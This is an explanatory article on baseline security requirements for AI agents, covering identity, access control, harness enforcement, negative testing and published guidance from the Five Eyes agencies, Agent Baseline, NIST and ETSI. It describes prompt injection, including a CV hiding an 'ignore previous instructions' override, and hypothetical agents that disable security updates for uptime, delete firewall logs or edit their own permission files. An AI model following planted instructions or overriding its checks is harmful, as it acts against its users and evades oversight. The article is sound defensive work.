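# Baseline security requirements for AI agents: identity, access, boundaries and visibility

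## What an AI agent is and why it needs its own security requirements

An AI agent is software that receives a goal, uses a model to decide how to pursue it, and acts through tools or connected systems. The model is usually a large language model, a program that takes in text and produces text. An agent can file an expense claim, for example, while a chatbot can explain how to file one. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) describes the difference as a loop in which the agent plans a step, acts, observes the result, adjusts, and repeats until it finishes the task or needs human input.

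AI agents often have access to mail, files, code and money, so several organizations have drawn up minimum security requirements for them. Most of the terms in these requirements come from older computer security, but agents are difficult to secure because of the way language models handle text.

### The parts of an agent

Suppose a company's accounts team runs an agent that reads supplier invoices from an email inbox, matches each one to a purchase order (the company's record of what it ordered and at what price) and prepares the payment. A second agent opens the attachments and passes back the supplier's name, the amount and the due date. Alice, who works in accounts, starts the first agent. She is allowed to approve payments of up to 50,000 euros. *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026), a guide from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI, works through the example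 of a similar agent that pays small invoices by itself, under a sample rule with a limit of 5,000.

The model inside Alice's agent only produces text, some of which is requests in a set format, such as a request to look up a purchase order. The harness is the ordinary software around the model that feeds it information and carries out the actions it chooses. It finds the request, applies whatever permission rules its builders wrote, performs the lookup, and adds the result to the model's next input. A tool is anything the harness can call this way, such as a mailbox search, a database query or a payment form. *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (Liu, 2026) separates the harness from the environment, meaning the files, databases and websites in which the agent acts, and from the platform, the commercial channel through which a customer gets the agent. Liu argues that many failures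 start in the harness. For example, destructive actions go through if it has no permission check, and the loop can run indefinitely if it doesn't limit the number of steps.

The word "harness" has no settled meaning. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* uses it for the instructions and guardrails under which the model operates, while Anthropic engineers also use it for the whole system that processes inputs and orchestrates tool calls. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* uses "harness" for the layer that runs the model and "scaffolding" for the instructions and tools the model works from. The distinction matters for security because the model might not follow a spending limit in its instructions, while a limit enforced by the software holds whatever the model writes.

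A component is any part an agent loads or calls: the model, its instructions, a tool, a plugin, a tool server (a program that offers tools to agents over a connection) or a skill file (written directions for one kind of job). Components can be added with little notice. *Agent Baseline*, a requirements paper by Familusi, Manning and colleagues from three software companies, points out that the same text file can be documentation in one folder and an agent skill in another. In many products, copying the file into the second folder is enough to install the skill.

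A run is one execution of an agent on one task, from start to finish. Alice's Tuesday batch of invoices is one run and her Wednesday batch is another, even if the software and the account are the same. A sub-agent is an agent that another agent starts or calls to do part of its task, like the attachment reader here. Alice's company designed its sub-agent in advance, but some systems create sub-agents on their own, according to *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with its counterparts in the other Five Eyes countries (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and New Zealand).

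Authentication checks who is calling a system, and authorization decides what that caller may do. When an invoice agent asks a payment system to prepare a transfer, authentication establishes which account sent the request, and authorization determines whether that account may prepare a transfer of this size to this supplier. A credential is a secret or signed token, such as a password or the digital key a program presents, that a system accepts as proof of who is calling or what the caller may do. Anyone with a copy can often use it. A service account belongs to a program instead of a person, and several programs may share one. A sandbox is a closed-off environment that restricts which files, networks and programs the code inside it can reach. A log is the record a system writes of events as they happen.

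### Instructions and data in one stream

AI agents need separate security requirements for two reasons. The less alarming one is that an agent's behaviour depends on the content it reads while running. Developers of a conventional invoice program specify in advance what it can do with an invoice, testers check it, and the same code runs until the next release. Familusi and colleagues describe an agent as software that is programmed while it runs by its users' instructions, tool results, retrieved documents and memory. If a note on a purchase order explains that the supplier will deliver in two parts, the agent should treat a half-size invoice differently, and the company bought the agent for that flexibility. But because of it, a review before release covers only part of what will determine the agent's behaviour.

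The other fact is that the model cannot reliably tell its user's instructions from instructions someone else has planted in the content it reads. Attackers exploit this through prompt injection. They hide instructions in content an agent reads, and the model follows them as if its user had given them. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives a mild example. A recruiter's system asks a model to score whether a CV meets a job's requirements. One candidate has added hidden text telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the CV for interview. The model receives the recruiter's request and the CV together, and it may well approve. The candidate needed no access to the recruiter's system except a way to send in a CV.

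Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into an ordinary web form and the database executes them. Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection by keeping the command separate from the user's text, so the database engine can never interpret that text as a command. David C argues that a language model offers no such separation to enforce, because it receives one sequence of tokens (words and fragments of words) and predicts the next. Developers can label the untrusted text, train the model to give it less weight, or run a detector over it. These measures help, but the model still has no built-in distinction between instructions and data, and David C thinks there is a good chance that prompt injection will never have a fix as complete as the one for SQL injection.

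The test results fit that view, though they have become quite good. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (TechRepublic, 2026) reports that OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of attacks that arrived directly through chat, but on 3.77% of those hidden in content that an agent processes. For the later GPT-6 Sol, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports 99.99% robustness against direct attacks and 97.13% against hidden ones, so a little under 3% of the hidden attacks still succeeded. These rates apply to deliberate attacks, not to ordinary invoices, but an attacker can try repeatedly because sending an invoice costs almost nothing. At 3.77% per attempt, eighteen malicious invoices give roughly even odds that at least one succeeds, under the simplifying assumption that attempts are independent. OpenAI calls robustness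 to such attacks a "hard, open problem".

Because new content can change the agent's behaviour mid-run, some checks must happen at the moment of action. Those checks cannot depend on the model's judgement, because the model may already be following a stranger's instructions. David C advises designers to assume, as the worst case, an attacker with direct access to every tool the model can call, and to constrain the system's actions with ordinary deterministic code. The same article cites a rule of thumb from an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model's privileges should drop to those of any party whose information it processes. This is a decent reason for Alice's company to have a separate attachment reader, which handles files from strangers and doesn't need access to the payment system. The protection is partial, since the main agent still reads whatever the attachment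 reader passes back.

### Where existing controls fit badly

Much of the trouble comes from how agents log in. Familusi and colleagues write that in most deployments today, the agent has no identity of its own but uses a person's credentials, inherits that person's permissions, and has its actions recorded as that person's. They give no figures, but one example is the browser agent in OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), which clicks and types inside the user's own browser, "just as you would". If the invoice agent works like this, the payment system can't distinguish it from Alice. The agent can do anything Alice can do, including approve a payment of 50,000 euros when its job was to prepare one, and the log will show that Alice approved it. A supplier who gets the agent to follow an instruction planted in an invoice can act with Alice's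 permissions. If the agent uses a shared service account instead, its actions are no longer recorded as Alice's, but the account alone doesn't show which person or agent initiated a payment.

Permissions have a different weakness, which appears even without an attacker. *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (Tran, Dhesi and colleagues, 2026) describes how traditional access control authenticates a caller once, grants it a fixed set of permissions, and judges every later action against that set. This is reasonable when the caller follows steps that developers have fixed in code. An agent chooses its own steps towards a goal, so it may hold a valid permission for everything it touches and still do something its user would object to, such as retrieving records the task does not need or sending them to an unsuitable outside tool. The Five Eyes agencies give the example of an agent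 whose goal is to maximise a system's uptime. It might disable security updates because they require reboots. A permission list can establish that the agent may change the update settings, but it does not cover the agent's reason for changing them.

An agent can also work faster than a person. According to Familusi and colleagues, its advantage is how quickly it interprets untidy results and picks the next action, so work that takes a person minutes or hours can take it seconds. They add that an agent does not act at raw machine speed, because each step waits for the model to produce its output and for a tool to finish. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents can still outpace human monitoring. Alice could read every payment her agent prepares, but then she would be doing much of the work she wanted it to take over. If she reads only a sample, some payments will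 take effect without anyone having checked them.

The agencies' hypothetical procurement scenario shows how these weaknesses compound. An organisation gives an agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and evaluates its permissions only at deployment. Other agents come to trust its outputs. An attacker compromises a low-risk tool in the agent's workflow and uses the agent's privileges to alter contracts and approve payments without triggering an alert. The audit logs look legitimate because a trusted identity performed every action. Security engineers call this a confused deputy, a privileged system that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting for them. They can usually fix the flaw in conventional software. David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy" because its designers can limit the damage but cannot remove the flaw.

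### The case for treating agents as ordinary IT

The Five Eyes agencies want agents secured within existing frameworks rather than through a separate discipline, using established principles such as least privilege (giving each account only the access it needs), layered defences, monitoring and incident response. They write that AI systems are "fundamentally IT systems" because they run on software and hardware, communicate over networks, and face many of the same threats as an organisation's other systems. A company with separate access systems for staff and agents also has to keep two sets of rules consistent, and the Coalition for Secure AI warns against building parallel "agent-only" systems.

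Yet in the same guidance the agencies write that governance mechanisms designed for people "do not always translate effectively" to autonomous agents. The Coalition takes a similar position, keeping existing identity systems as the base while holding that fixed accounts and one-time authentication cannot control an agent by themselves. These views are largely compatible because principles such as least privilege apply to the invoice agent as much as to a payroll program, while the usual implementations rest on assumptions that may not hold for agents. They assume that each account has one actor, that a day-long login serves one purpose, and that software will behave as it did when it was reviewed. An agent can break all three assumptions in routine use, so requirements for agents have to specify what older requirements could leave unsaid, such as which run an action belonged to and on whose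 behalf it happened.

The agencies also conclude, more bluntly, that organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. An agent that prepares payments of up to 50,000 euros is hard to reconcile with that advice, but companies will build such agents anyway.

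## What makes a requirement independent of technology

Suppose a company decides that its invoice agent may prepare payments but never approve them. A requirement states what must hold, which here is that no payment leaves the company's account until a person has approved it. A control is whatever makes the requirement hold, such as a check in the payment system that blocks any payment a person hasn't approved. A mechanism is the product, protocol or feature that performs the check, such as an approval screen in the company's accounting software. If the company changes its accounting software, it loses the mechanism and may have to rebuild the control, but the requirement stays the same.

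Published documents use these words loosely. Familusi and colleagues list 35 "capabilities" in the appendix to *Agent Baseline*, while Huszcza (2026), in *The Agent Baseline*, an article for the security company Snyk, calls the same items controls. The Five Eyes agencies call their items best practices. Because the labels vary, a reader has to check each sentence to see whether it is a technology-independent requirement. Such a requirement is a testable statement of what must hold in any implementation, and it names no product, protocol or model.

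### Four tests for a requirement

A requirement has to name the party it binds, because otherwise nobody is clearly at fault when it isn't met. For example, EN 303 645, a security baseline for internet-connected consumer devices from the European standards body ETSI (2020), requires the manufacturer to publish a policy for handling vulnerability reports. A buyer who can't find the policy knows the manufacturer is at fault. The party can be an organisation or software that an organisation controls, but it shouldn't be the model, because nobody can rely on a model to comply with a requirement such as "The agent must ignore instructions in attachments".

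A technology-independent requirement also has to state a property of the finished system and leave the method open. ETSI requires most devices to have a mechanism that "makes brute-force attacks on authentication mechanisms via network interfaces impracticable". (A brute-force attack tries one password after another.) Capping the number of attempts, lengthening the delays between them and locking the account appear only as examples, so a manufacturer may use a better method.

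Someone must be able to show that the requirement has not been met. For Alice's company, a single payment sent without approval would be enough.

Finally, the requirement has to still apply after a change of model, protocol or vendor. ETSI's definition of "best practice cryptography" does, because it names no algorithm and covers any cryptography that suits its use and has "no indications of a feasible attack with current readily available techniques". When researchers break a cipher, devices that rely on it stop complying, and ETSI doesn't have to change the definition. ETSI's rule on passwords does less well because it names a technology. It applies only where a device uses passwords, and requires each one to be unique to the device or chosen by the user, except in the factory default state. If manufacturers abandon passwords, the rule stops applying and gives no protection against a weak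 replacement.

### Applying the tests to published wording

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend authenticating all calls between agents, and from agents to services, "using mutual transport layer security to ensure non-repudiation". Transport layer security (TLS) is the protocol that encrypts most web traffic. Normally only the server proves its identity, but in mutual TLS the caller does too. Because the recommendation names a protocol, it would need rewriting if something replaced TLS, and it has no clear meaning for two agents that exchange messages inside one program. A technology-neutral version would require the operator to ensure that every service verifies which agent is calling before it acts, and refuses the call if it cannot verify the sender or someone has altered the content in transit.

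Non-repudiation is a different property. It means a sender can't credibly deny having sent a message, because a third party can check the proof. Mutual TLS doesn't provide this. The two ends protect their messages with shared keys, so either end could have fabricated a given message, and a recording of the session proves little to an outsider. A digital signature on each request comes closer, and the agencies separately recommend signing commands. A team could fully meet the TLS requirement and still lack the evidence it was meant to produce, a mistake that is easier to catch when the requirement names the property.

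Familusi and colleagues do better with AUT-09, their item on stolen credentials, which ends with the condition that "possession of an exfiltrated credential is insufficient to act with it". A tester can check this by copying a credential to another machine and trying to use it, whichever protocol issued it. But the item also specifies "sender-constrained mechanisms", a family of techniques that tie a credential to its holder, and because it starts with a verb, it doesn't say who must comply. Deleting the technique and adding "the operator shall ensure that" would fix both faults.

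The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise developers to embed strong identity management in agents, using managed identity services, decentralised identifiers or public key infrastructure (three ways of issuing and checking digital identities). "Strong" is too vague to test, since it is hard to think of an observation that would show an agent's identity management was not strong enough. A much better item on the same list is to deny access to any agent or key missing from the trusted registry, the authoritative record of approved agents. A tester can check this by starting an unregistered agent and seeing whether the system turns it away.

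The agencies also recommend structuring the prompt with a clear instruction hierarchy, so that the model gives some instructions priority over others. That is defensible in guidance written mainly for agents built on language models with prompts, but it doesn't apply to agents built on other kinds of model. Even with a hierarchy, a model may still follow a planted instruction. The requirement should be that content an agent reads cannot expand what the agent is able to do. An instruction hierarchy may help meet that requirement, but it is a weak control by itself.

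A single document often mixes properties and mechanisms. *Security Requirements for AI Agents* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2026), an individual draft posted with the Internet Engineering Task Force (which standardises internet protocols), specifies that agents in different organisations connect over mutual TLS. A "master agent" then validates access tokens under OAuth 2.1, a protocol for giving programs limited access to accounts. The draft also states that agents should not have direct access to secrets, which would make sense under any protocol. Naming protocols in such a draft is reasonable, because two companies' agents can't connect unless both sides use the same one, and requirements that state only outcomes wouldn't ensure that. But it means that much of the draft is a specification for making systems work together, despite its title.

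### The reference monitor

The separation of a security requirement from the mechanism that enforces it goes back at least to *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), written for the US Air Force. It reports a panel's work on how people with different security clearances could share one computer. The panel worried most about a malicious user, someone with a legitimate account who writes programs to get at other people's data. It proposed building on the reference monitor, the idea that a system checks every attempt by a program to access data, a device or another program against a list of what that user or program may do. Anderson gave the implementation a separate name, the reference validation mechanism, and set three conditions for it. It must be tamper-proof, the system must always invoke it, and it must be small enough to analyse and test completely.

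These conditions were specific enough to rule out a real product, the HIS 635 computer with the GCOS III operating system. Its hardware confined each program to its own area of memory, but programs needed the operating system for input and output, and most of the operating system ran with that check suspended, so the check was not always in force. The operating system could not serve as the mechanism itself, because at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions it was far too large to analyse completely, and testers had already broken into it several times.

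An agent's harness can meet all three conditions, though it won't do so automatically. Every tool call passes through the harness, which can check each one. But if a tool lets the agent run code of its own, that code can open files and network connections without making another tool call, so the check has to sit at the edge of the sandbox. Resistance to tampering depends partly on where the harness keeps its rules, since an agent that can edit its own permission file can remove the check. A whole harness may be too big to analyse, but it can be designed so that the part that compares a payment with a limit is small, perhaps a few dozen lines. Anderson similarly wanted security functions gathered into one or a few program modules.

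Neither the model nor a second model that supervises it can meet the conditions. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners suggest a secondary agent to validate new tasks against policy before execution. Designers can route every action through this agent, which satisfies the condition that the system always invoke the check. But anyone who can get text into the agent's input may be able to change its decision, and nobody knows how to analyse a large language model completely. A supervising model therefore can't replace an enforcement point, which is a place outside the model where a system can allow, refuse or halt an action. It may still be worth having, because it could notice a payment that is within the limit but makes no sense.

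Even a perfect reference monitor works only if each requester is correctly identified. Anderson assumed positive identification of every user, and described permissions as a matrix with a row for each user or program and a column for each resource. An agent that logs in as Alice has no row of its own, so a monitor that works correctly will give it Alice's permissions.

### Design principles and the consumer-device baseline

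Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, sets out eight design principles that also don't mention any specific machine. The examples in the right-hand column apply them to the invoice agent.

| Principle | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Economy of mechanism | Keep the design small and simple | One person can review the payment check in an afternoon |
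| Fail-safe defaults | Refuse access unless a rule permits it | A new tool stays unavailable until someone approves it |
| Complete mediation | Check every access to every object | The payment system checks each payment as well as the login |
| Open design | Do not depend on keeping the design secret | The limit holds even if a supplier has read the agent's instructions |
| Separation of privilege | Require two keys where feasible | The agent prepares a payment and a person approves it |
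| Least privilege | Give each program only what its job needs | The attachment reader cannot reach the payment system |
| Least common mechanism | Minimise the machinery that users share | Two colleagues' runs do not share a working folder |
| Psychological acceptability | Make protection easy to use correctly | The approval screen shows the supplier and the amount |

Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that these principles "serve best as warnings" rather than as absolute rules. A team has to turn each one into a requirement for a particular system before anyone can test it. Smith (2012) writes in *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* that least privilege and separation of privilege became staples of security practice, while simplicity and complete mediation "failed to thrive". Those last two correspond closely to Anderson's conditions that the check be small and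 always invoked, so a secure harness relies heavily on the principles that have fared worse.

EN 303 645 applied this style of requirement to mass-market products. ETSI's *CYBER; Cyber Security for Consumer Internet of Things* (2024), a later version of the standard, describes the provisions as "primarily outcome-focused, rather than prescriptive", so manufacturers can choose their own solutions. The standard has the modest goal of protecting against elementary attacks on basic design weaknesses, such as guessable passwords, and leaves fully testable requirements for specific devices to other standards.

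### Conformance by negative test

Saltzer and Schroeder call the prevention of all unauthorised use "a negative kind of requirement". It is hard to prove that a system meets it, because the designer has to show that they anticipated every possible threat. Ordinary use provides little evidence either way, since ordinary users don't try improper routes. Alice's agent could prepare invoices correctly for a year without anyone noticing that it can also approve them.

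A negative test attempts the forbidden action and checks that the system refuses it. For the invoice agent, the tester would first prepare an ordinary payment through the agent's account, because if that fails, a later refusal might only mean that the connection was down. The tester would then try to approve the payment from the same account and check the payment system's own records to confirm that no money moved.

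It's better to test the boundary by sending the approval request directly to the payment system, as if the model had already agreed to it. If the tester asks the model to approve a payment instead, the model may decline, and the tester then learns about its training but nothing about the payment system. The company can repeat the test after switching to another model, and the payment system should refuse the request in the same way. If it doesn't, the old model was responsible for some of the refusals that the company had attributed to the control.

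Familusi and colleagues pair each of their six outcomes with evidence of achievement, and some of it is of this kind. For example, their requirement to enforce which agents and components may run calls for evidence of blocked releases and components that lacked approval.

ETSI's *CYBER; Cyber Security for Consumer Internet of Things* (2021), the test specification for EN 303 645, sets out a full procedure for testing consumer devices. A supplier declares which provisions its device meets and describes how. A laboratory typically assesses the described design first and then the device itself, using tools it chooses. For passwords, the laboratory also looks for logins that the supplier didn't list, perhaps by scanning the device over the network, and an undocumented password login means a fail. Besides pass and fail, the laboratory may return an inconclusive verdict when the supplier provides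 too little information for a proper test. This would probably happen often with agents that a vendor hosts and customers can't inspect.

A refused attack is weaker evidence about a system's security than a successful break-in. Anderson wrote that the results of "tiger teams", groups that try to penetrate a system to expose its flaws, depend heavily on the team's skill. No known team had failed at the time, but if one did, the only conclusion would be that "the security state of the system is unknown". This is one reason the check has to be small enough for people to analyse directly as well as attack.

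Fail-safe defaults, which refuse any action the rules don't permit, also help. A mistake in the rules then tends to block legitimate work, and someone complains. In a system that allows everything except listed actions, a similar mistake lets an unwanted action through and may go unnoticed. A company that relies on a list of blocked actions therefore needs more thorough negative tests than one that relies on a list of permitted ones.

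### The objection that neutral requirements are not actionable

In August 2026 Snyk took *Agent Baseline* to a panel at Black Hat, a security conference. Huszcza says the most useful question came from a woman who had read the document and thought it was right, but still didn't know how to start. He largely concedes the point. The 35 items are a coverage test, not a plan, and a team that reads them as a to-do list sees a two-year programme and never starts. *Agent Baseline* also lacks a maturity model, which would describe good practice at early and later stages, so a start-up and a global bank face the same list.

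Assessors have a similar problem. ETSI acknowledges that its generic provisions can't yield specific criteria for every kind of implementation, and relies on the laboratory's experience to fill the gap. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) published amendments for these assessments because it considered the standard and its test specification too generic to use without them. Without that detail, two competent laboratories could presumably reach different verdicts on the same device.

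The main reply is that mechanisms go out of date quickly. ETSI gives future-proofing as a reason for its outcome-focused provisions, and older work supports this. Saltzer and Schroeder calculated that there are 456,976 possible four-letter passwords. That might be enough against an attacker typing guesses at a terminal, but a computer trying a million a second would get through them all in under half a second. A baseline that specified four letters would now be out of date, whereas a requirement that guessing be impracticable would still be usable. Likewise, Anderson's three conditions apply to a payment check written this year, while his analysis of GCOS III is mostly of historical interest.

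Neutral wording also helps buyers. Huszcza describes two products that vendors might both accurately sell as "agent governance". One inspects an agent's network traffic and can block it, and the other issues short-lived credentials. A company that owns both still hasn't tested how its agent behaves under attack, and may not realise this until it compares the products with a list of outcomes. Snyk sells agent security products and so has an interest in how buyers make that comparison, but the example still describes a real gap.

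The objection seems right about sequence, but it is a weak argument for writing products and protocols into a baseline. ETSI planned its consumer-device documents in layers, with the neutral baseline at the top. Below it would come a test specification, implementation guidance, and more prescriptive standards for particular products such as smart locks. If a protocol named in a lower layer goes out of date, the baseline does not have to change.

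Huszcza offers a first attempt at the missing sequence for agents, which depends on how a company uses them. Where developers run coding agents, the company should start by isolating them. Where many employees share one agent, it should start with identity and authority. Where agents act on customers and transactions, it should start with the ability to stop them and with checks on their output. Alice's agent is closest to the shared kind, which in Huszcza's examples includes a finance approver. On Monday, then, her company would give the agent its own identity and limit its authority to the invoices it is processing.

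## The published baselines and their standing

Alice's company could follow any of several published documents, none of which is binding on it. Six government agencies have published guidance for organisations that use agents. Three software companies have published a draft baseline, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has published a list of questions and a series of blog posts on agent identity. They agree on much of the technical advice but disagree on whether an agent should be involved in a 50,000-euro payment at all.

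### The Five Eyes guidance

On 1 May 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. The partners are the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the US National Security Agency, and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the UK. The paper is for governments, operators of critical infrastructure and industry.

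The agencies sort the risks into five groups and illustrate each with an invented case. The procurement agent with overly broad access, described earlier, illustrates privilege risks. For design and configuration risks, a customer-support agent keeps using permission decisions it stored at start-up, even after an attacker has taken over one of its components. For behaviour risks, an agent that installs patches also deletes the firewall logs because a malicious insider slipped that request into an ordinary instruction. Structural risks come from the connections between agents, as when one agent invents a result and the next accepts it as true. For accountability risks, several agents contribute to a wrong payment, and the logs are too scattered for anyone to work out which agent caused it.

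These groups overlap. The agencies file the patching agent under behaviour, but it could delete the logs only because it had write access across the file system and took the request from someone outside the privileged IT group. Calling the deletion a privilege risk would be at least as accurate. A company can use the groups to look for problems, but giving each one to a different team would be a mistake.

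After the risks, the agencies list more than a hundred recommended practices, arranged by stage of an agent's life. They address the design stage to developers, the development stage to developers and vendors, and the deployment and operation stages to vendors and operators. If Alice's company bought its agent, it can start with the last two stages and turn the earlier ones into questions for the vendor. Related advice is scattered, though: items on credentials appear under design, under operation and in an appendix of prerequisites, and the agencies don't rank them.

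They write that current evaluation methods can leave gaps that make reliable validation of agent security "nearly impossible". This helps to explain why they want organisations to keep agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. They also suggest considering other solutions for repetitive work, including cutting out low-value processes.

This guidance is voluntary, and its disclaimer says it is general material that should not be treated as legal advice. It could still matter after an incident if a regulator or insurer asks whether a company took reasonable care, because advice from six national agencies is hard to dismiss. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) has also released guidance on how the harness affects security, governance and operational risk.

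### Agent Baseline

Docker, Keycard and Snyk published *Agent Baseline* as a version 1.0 draft on 30 July 2026. Docker makes software for running programs in isolated environments, Keycard sells identity and authorization for agents, and Snyk sells security testing. Two people from each company drafted the white paper. It is addressed first to chief information security officers whose employers want to adopt agents quickly, and who often hear about an agent only after it has access to sensitive data.

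They complain that existing threat lists and risk frameworks describe what can go wrong without telling a company which capabilities it needs. Their own draft has six outcomes, which they divide into 35 items:

- Discover has seven, on knowing which agents and components exist and who owns them.
- Constrain has four, on which components may run and what a running agent can reach.
- Authorize has nine, on identity and on authority for a particular task.
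- Observe has six, on monitoring and on evidence of what happened.
- Validate has four, on testing agents, their components and what they produce.
- Respond has five, on stopping an agent, revoking its access and keeping essential work going.

The number of items under an outcome is a poor guide to its importance, and the items' types are more informative. Only eight of the 35 items have the type "enforcement", four under Constrain and four under Authorize. The others call for records, decisions, detection, evidence, tests or a response. A company that measured its progress by counting items could therefore complete many of them before its systems blocked anything.

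The white paper also follows one job, replacing a vulnerable software package, through four stages of decreasing supervision. First, a developer watches a coding agent on a laptop. The agent then works in the background, later becomes a service that many people use, and finally starts by itself at night in response to a security advisory. For each stage, the white paper identifies the items that become more important. This makes the draft easier to apply than the catalogue alone, at least for a company whose agents write code.

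All three companies sell products in this area, and Docker's *A new security baseline for enterprise agentic adoption* (2026) announces the draft and describes Docker's own sandboxes and governance software on the same page. Kamil Potrec of Keycard, who drafted the white paper with Familusi and colleagues, writes that none of the three companies covers all six outcomes. That makes it less likely that they simply wrote down what they already sell, but they may still have given less attention to the parts they don't sell. Agentpedia (2026), a website of guides to AI development tools, reports that the project acknowledges an imbalance. According to the project's statement on its origins, Discover, Observe and Respond are less developed than the outcomes closest to the three companies' products. The item counts don't reflect this, since Discover has seven items and Constrain only four.

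Agentpedia reports that the project says its draft is not a standard and has no conformance programme, so a vendor that advertises itself as "Agent Baseline compliant" is claiming a status that doesn't exist. The project's rules for contributors require every item to include a line on what evidence would show that a company has achieved it, but the catalogue did not yet contain those lines when Agentpedia examined it. The white paper describes such evidence only for the six outcomes, so a company that wants to run negative tests on single items has to write most of them itself.

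Sources also differ on whether the items' identifiers are permanent. Huszcza says they are, so readers can cite one in an audit finding or a policy and still find it later. Agentpedia reports that the promise never to renumber takes effect only with the final version 1.0. Until then, anyone who cites AUT-09 in a contract should also record the draft version.

### After the comment period

Docker accepted comments on the draft until 30 September 2026. It asked people to identify missing controls, provide evidence that a control is ineffective, and point out requirements that take more effort than they are worth. A final version 1.0 does not seem to have appeared since, so the 35 items remain a draft.

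The companies published a companion document, Agent Baseline's *The Secure Software Factory* (2026), on 13 October. It is a reference architecture (a model design that others can adapt) for systems in which agents turn a request into tested code. It places four boundaries around each agent, covering the sandbox, the network, the supply of components, and identity and access. It applies these boundaries at three levels of autonomy, depending on whether a developer, a fixed workflow or another agent chooses the next step. The document is numbered version 1 but is open for comment.

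Aleyner (2026), in *From baseline to Secure Software Factory*, credits the text to practitioners from seven companies: Docker, Keycard, Socket, Tessl, Tracebit, Browserbase and Tailscale. Snyk is not one of them. More companies should bring more kinds of experience, but these are again mostly firms with something to sell to builders of agents. Aleyner also mentions conversations with security leaders at large finance and insurance companies, without naming them.

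Huszcza conceded in August that the baseline lacked a maturity model. The new document supplies one, but only for software factories. Huszcza believes that very few companies operate a software factory, while Aleyner writes that many engineering teams have started building them. Both may be right, because a team can start building one long before it operates one, but the first detailed guidance still covers a use that most companies don't have yet. Alice's company could apply the four boundaries to its invoice agent, but it would get little help in choosing a sensible first stage for an accounts department.

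### NIST's questions and blog posts

NIST has no finished baseline for agents. In January 2026, its Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked the public for information about securing agent systems. In February, NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, which works with companies on example solutions to security problems, published a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026).

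The concept paper consists largely of basic questions, which suggests that NIST considers the answers too unsettled for a standard. NIST asks how AI agents differ from other software agents, and how systems of agents differ from microservices (the small cooperating programs that make up many modern applications). It asks how a company might identify its agents and what information an agent's identity needs to include. It also asks what support people see for the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting models to tools, and which identity standards would need to change.

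One response to the January request came from the OpenID Foundation (2026), which maintains protocols for logging in to one service with an account from another. Its community group on AI and identity said that agents and their users expect fine-grained decisions from identity systems, but that the technology for making them is still maturing in use and deployment. The group's members include security vendors and large technology companies, so they have an interest in more work on identity. Their point is still plausible, given how many agents log in as the people who use them.

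In August, NIST began a series of blog posts that are not binding but show which way the institute is leaning. The first, *Back to the Future* (Fisher, 2026), argues for a strong identity foundation for agents. NIST also holds that an agent needs its own identifiers and credentials, tied to the identity of the user or system operating it, and that existing methods of delegating access can serve many uses of agents. This is more optimistic than the OpenID group's answer, though the two are compatible if the methods exist and few companies have deployed them properly. The second post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026), appeared on 27 October and covers the design of systems that manage agent identity.

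NIST's control overlays may eventually have more authority. An overlay selects and adjusts controls from NIST's large catalogue of security controls, Special Publication 800-53, for a particular kind of system. In August 2025 NIST proposed a set of overlays for AI, including one for single agents and one for multi-agent systems. Federal information security law already requires US federal agencies to apply the catalogue, so an overlay lets them cover agents without a new legal regime. Overlays would also fit the Five Eyes agencies' wish to secure agents within existing frameworks. A private company such as Alice's could use an overlay voluntarily.

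### Narrower and more general documents

The Coalition for Secure AI published a voluntary paper on agent identity in April 2026. Its argument and rules are meant for security and risk leaders, and its design for architects. Its central proposal is a short-lived identity for each agent, tied to verifiable facts such as a signature of the agent's current code and model. Systems would check the identity and those facts whenever the agent does something critical. The paper covers identity in more depth than the Five Eyes guidance, but a company would need other documents for the other baseline requirements.

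*Security Requirements for AI Agents* is an individual draft by Ni, Liu and colleagues, and has less standing than its title suggests. Anyone can post such a draft with the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF). It expires after six months unless its authors renew it, and it becomes a standard only if a working group adopts it and the wider organisation approves the result. A buyer who sees a product advertised as following "the IETF requirements" should ask which document the seller means. OpenAI's August 2026 guide for enterprises is a vendor's advice on a market it sells to, and OpenAI can change it whenever its products change.

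ETSI also has an AI standard, EN 304 223, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems*, which grew out of a voluntary UK government code of practice. It sets out 13 principles across five phases, from secure design to the end of a system's life, and assigns duties to developers, system operators and data custodians. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners list it among their further resources. It is the most formal document of the group, because national standards bodies across Europe have to adopt a European standard as their own. Companies have to comply with it only if a law or contract requires them to. It covers AI systems in general, so the same principles apply to a chatbot and a payment agent.

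The table compares the main documents. A dash means that the matter is not among a document's main subjects.

| Document | Identity | Access | Boundaries | Visibility | Stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian Signals Directorate and partners | Separate keys for each agent | Minimum privileges, with a check at each request | Isolation and a list of approved tools | Registry, logs and live monitoring | Interruption and rollback, in scattered items |
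| Familusi and colleagues | Part of Authorize | Most of Authorize | Constrain | Discover and Observe | Respond |
| NIST, concept paper and posts | Main subject | Main subject | – | – | – |
| Coalition for Secure AI | Short-lived and tied to code and model | Fresh check at each critical operation | – | Audit trail for each agent identity | Isolation and revocation |
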